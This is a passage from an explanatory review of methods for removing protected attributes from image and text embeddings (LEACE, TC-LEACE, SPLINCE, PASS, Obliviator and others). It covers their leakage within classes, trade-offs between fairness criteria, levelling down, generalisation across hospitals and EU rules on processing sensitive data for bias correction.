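He and colleagues tested both filters on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The target is pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. The protected attribute is a chest tube, which reveals past treatment because doctors use it to drain the air. In their scenario, a hospital receives embeddings for detecting pneumothorax and uses its own patients' records to infer who else has had a tube.

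A tube appears in 1,253 of the 3,196 X-rays with pneumothorax but in only 170 of the others. This association is strong (β = 0.77), so someone who knows only the diagnosis can predict tubes with an AUC of ½ + β/2, or 0.886. He and colleagues therefore count as leakage only the information about tubes that the embedding adds to the diagnosis, and measure it by how well an attacker detects tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

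The embeddings in the table come from RAD-DINO, a model pretrained on chest X-rays. For the row "Tube, same diagnosis", the researchers trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on filtered embeddings and used whichever did better on validation data.

| AUC | No filter | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
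| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, all patients, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

For linear classifiers, TC-LEACE avoids about three-quarters of the accuracy loss that LEACE causes, and it leaks about as much. Both results passed tests that the researchers had specified in advance, though after exploring the same X-rays. The advantage nearly disappears for a recipient who trains a small neural network. Such a network loses only 0.021 in accuracy with LEACE, because LEACE mostly hides the diagnosis from linear classifiers without removing it.

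After LEACE, tubes remain detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The last row could lead an auditor to miss this, because the attacker's AUC of 0.804 is below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone allows. An auditor using the same comparison would rate TC-LEACE as the leakier filter, because it keeps the link between tubes and diagnosis.

LEACE hurts classification mainly for patients who have a tube. On the original embeddings, the linear classifier distinguished pneumothorax with a tube from X-rays showing neither condition with an AUC of about 0.95. The AUC fell to 0.61 after LEACE and to 0.89 after TC-LEACE. Part of TC-LEACE's benefit could come from preserving the tube as a shortcut. But TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on untreated patients, who have no tube to serve as a clue. For them, the AUC was 0.854 with TC-LEACE, 0.808 with LEACE and 0.886 without a filter.

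The guarantees hold exactly only on the data used to fit a filter. TC-LEACE estimated one of its directions from only about 100 X-rays with a tube but no pneumothorax. On new patients without pneumothorax, the linear attacker reached 0.651 after TC-LEACE and 0.608 after LEACE. In a later analysis, He and colleagues fitted the filters on the same embeddings that the hospital would release. Linear attackers then fell to chance after TC-LEACE (0.502 and 0.483 in the two classes), and a neural network fell to 0.655, compared with 0.740 after LEACE. A hospital that has all the labels could do this, but the analysis did not measure how much it would reduce diagnostic accuracy.

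One existing defence made leakage worse. It estimates the average difference between the embeddings of patients with and without tubes, then subtracts the estimated effect from each patient's embedding according to the patient's tube label. Much of that difference is due to pneumothorax, so the method shifts the embeddings of patients with the same diagnosis but different tube labels by different amounts, which creates a new sign of the tube. A neural network's AUC for detecting tubes within the diagnosis classes rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 for another medical model.

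### Eighty-five pairs of CelebA attributes

The X-ray study covers only one pair of target and protected attribute. To see how the results depend on the association between the two, He and colleagues also used 85 pairs of CelebA labels, such as smiling as the target and high cheekbones as the protected attribute. They took embeddings from the general-purpose models CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE.

| Attacker after LEACE | AUC, range over the four models |
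|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit the filter | 0.500 |
| Linear, new photographs | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Small neural network, new photographs | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The score of exactly 0.5 follows from the mathematics, so it is not evidence of privacy. A developer who relied on this check alone would miss nearly all the leakage. Among people with the same target label, attackers still averaged between 0.860 and 0.900 after LEACE, keeping 92% to 97% of the advantage over chance they had on the original embeddings.

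The attributes in most of the 85 pairs are weakly associated, and LEACE does little harm to classification for those pairs. For linear classifiers, AUC on pairs of people from different groups, which the theory concerns, fell by only 0.011 to 0.014 on average. Predictions of this loss from the original embeddings were off by about 0.003 on average, so a developer can estimate the loss before filtering.

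Across all the CelebA pairs, TC-LEACE had a lower average performance loss than LEACE for every model, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the planned correction for multiple tests. The improvement was mostly in the most strongly associated third of the pairs, where TC-LEACE eliminated about two-thirds of the loss. There was almost no difference in the middle third, and TC-LEACE was slightly worse in the weakest third, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one. Leakage within classes did not increase.

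### SPLINCE

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduced SPLINCE to try to preserve more task-relevant information than LEACE while keeping global guardedness. SPLINCE also requires the covariance between the embedding and the target to stay exactly the same. Of all the linear edits that meet both conditions, it makes the smallest change.

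In the two-number example, LEACE reduces the covariance between the first number and hair colour from 1 to 0.64. SPLINCE restores it by setting the first number to (e₁ − 0.6e₂)/0.64 and the second to 0.6 times that value. Both are constant multiples of LEACE's output, so a linear classifier trained on them can shrink its weights and make exactly the same predictions as one trained on LEACE's output.

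Holstege and colleagues proved that this is true in general. Any two filters that remove the same direction lead to the same predictions from a linear classifier trained afterwards without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). He and colleagues found the same in practice, with SPLINCE and LEACE differing by at most 0.009 in AUC on the chest X-rays. Their theorem also applies to SPLINCE, which preserves the linear signal of the target by design and so must leave information about the attribute within classes when target and attribute are associated.

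SPLINCE can still help when developers use regularisation or keep the existing classifier. Regularisation penalises large weights, so a classifier can use a stronger signal more easily. Holstege and colleagues varied how often the training biographies of professors described men, then tested on biographies in which profession and sex were unrelated. As the association between profession and sex in the training data grew, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE in both average and worst-group accuracy.

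They also applied the filters to the pixels of 10,000 CelebA photographs, removing smiles and preserving glasses. SPLINCE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them. This and the coloured lips in Quadrianto and colleagues' filtered faces suggest that a filter designed to protect one target may exaggerate its signs.

### Adversarial training of face and medical embeddings

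Researchers can also train the filter against classifiers that try to recover the attribute, instead of using a formula. In 2021, Dhar, Gleason and colleagues did this for face recognition with *PASS*, the Protected Attribute Suppression System, which is unrelated to the data-substitution method of the same name. Face-recognition systems often store embeddings instead of photographs. A thief who obtains the embeddings and the network that produced them can run other photographs, labelled by sex, through the network, train a sex classifier on the resulting embeddings and apply it to the stolen ones.

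PASS converts each stored embedding of 512 numbers into one of 256. It is trained to keep the information that identifies the person while lowering the confidence of several sex classifiers. The penalty is based on whichever classifier remains most confident. Because PASS works on stored embeddings, nobody has to retrain the recognition network or process the original photographs again.

Using several classifiers helps only if they are not all trained at once. If every classifier learns to detect sex from the same part of the embedding, the filter can move that information to another part. Once all the classifiers have learned to detect it there, they can no longer detect it in the original part, so the filter can move it back. Dhar and colleagues therefore update one classifier at a time, so that the others can still detect sex from the earlier parts.

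| Embeddings | Accuracy of a retrained sex classifier | Correct matches at 1 false match in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original (ArcFace) | 82.1% | 92.9% |
| PASS, all classifiers updated together | 81.8% | not reported |
| PASS, one classifier at a time | 73.7% | 91.9% |
| PASS for sex and skin tone together | 68.4% | 88.1% |

The one-at-a-time schedule accounts for nearly all of the improvement, but the retrained classifier is still right almost three times in four. Its accuracy of only 82% on the original embeddings suggests that a stronger attacker might recover more. As with PrivacyNet, sex also can't be removed completely, because the embeddings must still identify everyone. After training against sex, the gap between men's and women's rates of correct matches shrank at two of the three thresholds but grew from 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points at the third.

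*FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026) changes the pretrained model itself. The model learns to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from retinal images paired with clinical notes. The notes can introduce bias. A note may describe the patient as a "28-year-old white, non-Hispanic female", and training the image embedding to match that note encourages it to encode her age, race, ethnicity and sex.

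Elhabebe and colleagues used a language model to rewrite each note without personal details and then produce five versions with random details. They trained the text encoder to give all versions of a patient's note similar embeddings, which discourages it from representing age or race. For the images, they combined a penalty on mutual information with several adversaries trained to predict the patient's attributes.

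A single FairEnc model covers race, sex, ethnicity and language. Elhabebe and colleagues report strong diagnostic performance and smaller differences between groups. These differences are in the model's diagnoses, so they do not show how well a retrained attacker could read the attributes from the embeddings. FairEnc also requires access to the model's weights, and anyone with stored embeddings has to recompute them.

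### Nonlinear erasers and their limits

Neural networks can still find much of the sensitive attribute in embeddings after linear filtering. Belrose and colleagues doubt that a nonlinear filter can work in general without ruining the data, unless its designer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an embedding could contain the attribute in encrypted form, which a filter could not practically detect.

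Embeddings from ordinary models may be easier to filter than images. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove attributes from text embeddings in many small steps. At each step, an encoder reduces the embedding's dependence on the attribute. This dependence is measured by HSIC, the same pairwise comparison that Quadrianto and colleagues used for images. A second calculation then makes the remaining useful information more prominent, so that the next encoder is less likely to discard it.

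Akbari and colleagues tried to recover the sensitive attribute from the filtered embeddings with several nonlinear classifiers and reported the most accurate one. On three datasets, earlier methods fell 8 to 14 percentage points short of complete removal, while Obliviator reduced the classifiers' accuracy to close to chance. The loss in task accuracy depended on the embeddings. Removing sex from the embeddings of a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model only slightly reduced accuracy in predicting professions when profession labels were available. The loss grew when the researchers strengthened the association between race and sentiment in a set of social-media posts, as the information bound would suggest. None of these tests used images.

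Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an encoder and decoder much like SABAF's, but on an embedding E instead of an image. If Z is the encoder's output and A the attribute, the loss is

L = (mean squared reconstruction error) + λ · HSIC(Z, A).

SABAF returns the decoder's output, whereas this method releases Z. This method uses no target labels, but on the biographies it kept more information about professions than Obliviator did at the same level of leakage, even when Obliviator had the profession labels.

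Simai and colleagues also prove that an ideal version would be optimal. If Z is independent of A, and Z and A together always reconstruct E perfectly, then Z contains everything in E except what the attribute accounts for. Their proof assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the attribute, which is false for blond hair and heavy makeup. In a simulation, they find that small departures from this assumption do little harm. The proof does not guarantee that training will reach the ideal.

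The same maximum appears in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, by Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025). It follows from the information bound, with the whole embedding E as the target and no leakage allowed:

I(Z;E) ≤ H(E|A).

If a filter can reach the limit, it can remove a yes-or-no attribute while losing at most one bit of the embedding's information. But even one bit can matter a great deal. For example, CelebA's blond label has an entropy of only 0.60 bits, so the lost bit could include everything about whether a person is blond.

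Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues derive filters for cases where the number of possible embeddings is finite and each embedding occurs in only one group. These filters match the embeddings of one group with those of the other, much as the digit filter paired even digits with odd ones. Finding the best match is computationally intractable in general, so they use an approximation that comes within 0.53 bits of the optimum.

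Even a perfect nonlinear filter of this kind would not prevent leakage within classes. He and colleagues prove that if target and attribute are associated, and Z is independent of the attribute but still informative about the target, then Z must reveal something about the attribute to anyone who knows the target. This can also happen without an association. Suppose half of all women and half of all men are blond, and Z records only whether a person is a blond woman or a non-blond man. On its own, Z reveals nothing about sex, but anyone who also knows the person's hair colour can work out their sex.

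He and colleagues do not offer a nonlinear filter that works within classes. If nonlinear attackers are a concern, they recommend developing such a filter or using access restrictions and data-use agreements to control who receives the embeddings.

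## Whether removing the attribute makes decisions fairer

If a filter worked perfectly, no attacker could tell women from men in the filtered photographs. Every later classifier would satisfy demographic parity, the criterion that Li and colleagues chose for SABAF. Whether its decisions would also be fairer depends on why the two groups originally had different rates.

### When parity and equalized odds conflict

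In the earlier example of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, a flawless classifier labels 240 women and 20 men blond. It satisfies equalized odds but violates parity by 22 percentage points. With a perfect filter, classification satisfies parity but violates equalized odds. The best such filter for this population replaces each photograph with the code "blond", "unclear" or "not blond", and a classifier must then label the "unclear" photographs as blond or not blond.

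| Blond-hair classifier | Positive rate, women / men | True positive rate, women / men | False positive rate, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless, no filter | 24% / 2% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Perfect filter, "unclear" read as not blond | 2% / 2% | 8% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Perfect filter, "unclear" read as blond | 24% / 24% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 22% |

In the second row, the classifier finds every blond man but only one blond woman in twelve. In the third, it finds everyone who is blond but also mislabels 220 men as blond. In both rows, the classifier satisfies parity but not equalized odds.

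No classifier could satisfy both criteria and still be useful, for the same reason that embeddings cannot be guarded both globally and within classes. If women and men have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), their positive rates differ by 0.22 × (TPR − FPR). Parity requires this difference to be zero, so the classifier would have to label non-blond people as blond as often as it labels blond people as blond.

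Parity is the sensible criterion when the labels are suspect. CelebA's annotators labeled 68% of the women and 28% of the men attractive, and a classifier that predicted this label perfectly would satisfy equalized odds while reproducing the annotators' taste. The same applies to a hiring system trained on the decisions of managers who preferred men.

Equalized odds makes more sense when the label records a fact, such as a confirmed diagnosis, and the groups truly differ. Equal opportunity is enough if only one kind of error does serious harm. The choice is harder for loans, which Li and colleagues use as an example. If one group repays less often because employers have paid its members less, equalized odds allows the groups' approval rates to differ, while parity requires them to be equal. Choosing between the two is a moral decision about who should bear the consequences of that lower pay.

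### Protection from unknown users

The best argument for removing an attribute completely is a case that Madras and colleagues describe. A data owner sells embeddings to *indifferent* buyers, who care only about accuracy, and to *adversarial* buyers, who want to discriminate. The owner cannot check the error rates of either kind of buyer, so any protection has to be in the data.

Madras and colleagues prove that the best possible attacker's accuracy limits the parity gap of every later classifier. Suppose a buyer's classifier gives positive answers to 50% of women and 20% of men, a parity gap of 30 percentage points. An attacker could use it to guess "woman" for each positive answer and "man" for each negative one. With equal numbers of women and men, the attacker would be right for 50% of the women and 80% of the men, or 65% overall. In general, a parity gap of d gives an attacker an accuracy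 of (1 + d)/2, so if the best possible attacker has an accuracy of a, no classifier's gap can exceed 2a − 1.

An attacker accuracy of 55% would limit every buyer to a gap of 10 points. Against SABAF's recommended filter, the retrained attacker reached 84.74%, which allows a gap of 69 points, and a stronger attacker would raise that limit further. An indifferent buyer's hair classifier would probably stay well below the limit, because sex only partly predicts hair colour, but an adversarial buyer could come close to it. A partial filter can therefore make careless users fairer while offering little protection from malicious ones, who may learn a person's sex from a name or a purchase history anyway.

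Madras and colleagues tested the case of the indifferent buyer on insurance claims and physician records from over 60,000 patients. They trained an encoder to hide the protected attribute, whether a patient was over 70. They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on its embeddings for ten new tasks, each predicting whether a patient had filed a claim for a particular kind of condition. They measured unfairness as the difference in false positive rates between the two age groups plus the difference in false negative rates.

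| Input to the ten new classifiers | Average unfairness |
|---|---|
| Original records | 0.26 |
| Embeddings from an ordinary network | 0.24 |
| Embeddings from a network penalised for unfair predictions on its own task | 0.23 |
| Embeddings trained against an attacker | 0.16 |

The adversarially trained embeddings gave the fairest classifier on seven of the ten tasks, with only a slightly larger loss of accuracy than the other embeddings. Penalising unfair predictions on one task hardly improved fairness on the others, which supports the case for filtering the data itself. However, the encoder was not target-agnostic, because it was trained for equalized odds and its attacker therefore needed the labels of an original task, a measure of patients' risk of death. The owner can also promise fairness only for populations like the one used for training, since Lechner and colleagues proved that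 no useful embedding can guarantee fairness for every population.

### Equality by making people worse off

An organisation that is both the data owner and the user can check its own error rates. A classifier can close the gap between groups by making more errors on the group it had classified more accurately, which philosophers call *levelling down*, so a smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement.

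In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) applied existing fairness methods to 13 CelebA labels and compared each with the same network trained without it. The methods included oversampling, generated images and adversarial removal of sex from a network's features. All of them lowered accuracy for both women and men, including whichever sex the network already classified less accurately.

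They attribute this to the capacity of modern networks. A large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, so the true positive rates for women and men are both close to 100% during training, and a penalty on the gap between them has almost nothing to correct. The gap appears on new photographs, where the network generalises less well for one group. Since a classifier that guesses at random also satisfies equal opportunity, almost anything that makes the network worse can narrow the gap.

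Zietlow and colleagues instead generated new faces by blending similar ones, and added most of them to whichever group had the lowest accuracy on held-out images. The table gives averages over 32 labels before and after the faces were added.

| Groups compared | Training images | Worst-group accuracy | Equal-opportunity gap, women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 10,000 | 85.7% → 85.9% | 23.2 → 25.0 points |
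| Four combinations of sex and target | 160,000 | 61.7% → 68.1% | 22.0 → 12.3 points |

In the first row, the worse-served group gained slightly while the gap widened, so a developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected an improvement. In the second row, both measures improved, although average accuracy fell by 1.6 points. The choice of groups also helps explain why Sagawa and colleagues could raise worst-group accuracy so much. They compared four groups, including the very small group of blond men, on which an ordinary network has far more room to improve.

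It is less clear how far this objection applies to filters. Zietlow and colleagues tested no image filter, and their explanation covers only criteria that a perfect classifier satisfies, so it does not cover parity. The filter of Quadrianto and colleagues partly levelled down, since it lowered the true positive rate for women labelled attractive while raising the rate for men. SABAF traded a loss of five points on images that follow the bias for a gain of 33 on those that go against it.

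In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that levelling down is also morally wrong in most settings where developers now use these methods. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it finds 60 of 100 cases among Black patients and 80 of 100 among white patients. The developers can first reclassify borderline Black patients as high risk, which might raise 60 to 70 but also cause more false alarms. If going further would cause too many false alarms, they can still equalise the rates by reclassifying borderline white patients as low risk, which lowers 80 to 70. The system then misses cancer in ten more white patients, and this second change helps no Black patient.

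Software takes this second step by default because equal opportunity requires equal rates but doesn't specify how high they should be. A program that maximises accuracy under that constraint changes the least certain predictions in both groups, since changing those reduces accuracy the least. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on census and credit data. In both cases, the rates converged partly because the better-off group's rate fell. Papers that report only the difference between groups don't show this drop.

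Their objection applies where one group's loss does not cause the other's gain, as in diagnosis, where diagnosing one patient does not leave fewer diagnoses for others. By contrast, if an employer has ten interviews to give, offering more of them to women leaves fewer for men.

### When sex or age is medically relevant

A filter trained without a target cannot distinguish a misleading shortcut from a real cause. Breast cancer is far rarer in men than in women, but a screening system that satisfied demographic parity would have to flag both equally often. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, use breast cancer as their example of a disease in which sex is a direct cause. In such cases, they recommend matching a model's reliance on the attribute to the attribute's true causal effect instead of eliminating that reliance.

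That effect can be hard to establish. Race, for instance, may be linked to disease through income or living conditions, and the strength of this link varies between places and over time. Yang and colleagues let those who deploy a model decide whether it should use race as a proxy for such causes. Sharma's matched pairs suggest that medical networks use age and sex mostly as shortcuts, but the pairs included only retinal photographs and chest X-rays, so a developer has to check each disease separately.

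### From one hospital to another

A correction that works well for one group of patients may not work for another. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from one hospital in Boston and tested them on images from five other collections.

| Dataset | Location | Images | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | training and home tests |
| CheXpert | Stanford, California | 222,792 | outside tests |
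| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | outside tests |
| NIH | Bethesda, Maryland | 112,120 | outside tests |
| SIIM | Bethesda, Maryland | 11,582 | outside tests |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | outside tests |

The models' four tasks were to detect an enlarged heart, detect fluid around the lungs, detect a collapsed lung, and recognise an X-ray with no finding. For each task, the researchers measured how much the rate of missed illness varied across groups defined by age, race, sex, or sex and race together.

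In Boston, an ordinary model missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Methods including adversarial removal closed that gap and had a similar AUC.

The models that were most accurate in Boston also tended to be the most accurate elsewhere, but fairness was less predictable. For detecting fluid around the lungs, the fairness gaps between age groups in Boston and elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98 across models, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be fairer elsewhere. For detecting a collapsed lung, the correlation for gaps between groups defined by both sex and race was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute had negative correlations, and three more had positive ones below 0.5.

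A gap can appear even if a model gets worse for everyone, if it does so by different amounts. One uncorrected model, trained at Stanford, classified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, producing a gap of 3.2 points. Models also commonly perform worse overall at outside sites. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) at such sites.

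These results contain some of the best evidence for removing the attribute, though they are often a reason for caution about fairness corrections. Yang and colleagues asked how a hospital should choose a model when it has only its own data. Choosing the model whose features revealed least about the attribute worked better than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap on that data. Of the six training methods, adversarial removal gave the smallest average gap at outside sites, across 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute.

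However, their attacker was a logistic regression, so "revealed least" means revealed least to a linear classifier. Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, so the outside results for race come from a single site. The extremely small P values that Yang and colleagues report for these comparisons also appear to come from 1,000 resamplings of the same 42 settings, and they indicate little about the size of the advantage.

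Another drawback of correction concerned calibration. A risk score is *calibrated* if about 30% of the patients to whom it assigns a 30% risk are ill, and likewise for other levels of risk. In recognising X-rays with no finding, models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger differences in calibration. The correlation was −0.85 for age and −0.73 for sex. A doctor who relied on the score could then overestimate the risk in one group and underestimate it in another.

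### Removing an attribute requires recording it

Training a filter requires labels for the attribute it removes, and checking for leakage requires more of them. Under European law, the rules for collecting these labels depend on the attribute.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. CED (2026), a paper from the Council of European Dentists, lists these categories, which include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health, sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify a person. Sex and age are not among them. A company that labels photographs by sex or age must therefore follow the GDPR's ordinary rules, while one that labels them by race also needs an exception. This distinction matters less in medicine, because a patient's X-ray is health data whichever attribute the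 filter removes.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a, an exception for correcting bias, to the EU's AI Act. The regulation was published on 24 July 2026 and its amendments entered into force three days later, according to the Slovenian news report *Nova pravila za umetno inteligenco*. Under the wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, providers of high-risk systems may "exceptionally" process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must protect people's fundamental rights and meet a list of conditions, the first of which is that they could not do this effectively with other data, including synthetic data.

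Under that condition, a provider that wanted to label real faces by race for a filter might have to explain why generated faces would not be enough, because SABAF performed about as well when its auxiliary data were generated faces as when they were real ones. The main obligations for high-risk systems do not apply yet. AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems in products that already have their own safety rules.

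### Keeping the attribute and checking error rates

The main alternative is to leave the images unchanged and use the labels to find out which groups the classifier performs poorly on. Meister and colleagues recommend this approach after finding cues to gender throughout their images. They advise developers to use models that account for group differences and to report results separately for each group.

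Zietlow and colleagues suggest judging a classifier by its error rate in the worst-served group, and collecting more data from that group if the rate is too high. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group. In the cancer example, a minimum of 70% would require the system to find ten more cases among Black patients and would leave the 80% rate for white patients unchanged. The rates would still differ, but no cancers would be missed in order to equalize them. Mittelstadt and colleagues still consider parity and equal opportunity useful as warnings that a system may be harming one group.

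When the task is known, this approach can also work better than a filter, as the equal-opportunity constraint did on the Adult census data.

To enforce a minimum true positive rate for each group, developers need labels for both the target and the protected attribute, and they need new labels for every new task and every new hospital. They also need to limit false alarms, because a classifier can meet the minimum by calling everyone ill. If developers meet the minimum by giving each group its own threshold, the system needs each patient's group as an input when it makes a decision, and two patients with the same score may receive different answers.

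Measurements on small groups are unreliable. If a classifier correctly identifies 80% of blond men, a test on CelebA's 180 blond men has a standard error of 3 percentage points. With only 20 people, such as the patients of one race, sex and age range who have a rare disease, the standard error is 9 points, so the true rate could easily be far below the minimum even if the measured rate looks acceptable.

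Checking error rates also works only for an organisation that can see the classifier's decisions and is willing to correct them. It does not protect the data owner in Madras and colleagues' example once a buyer has the data.
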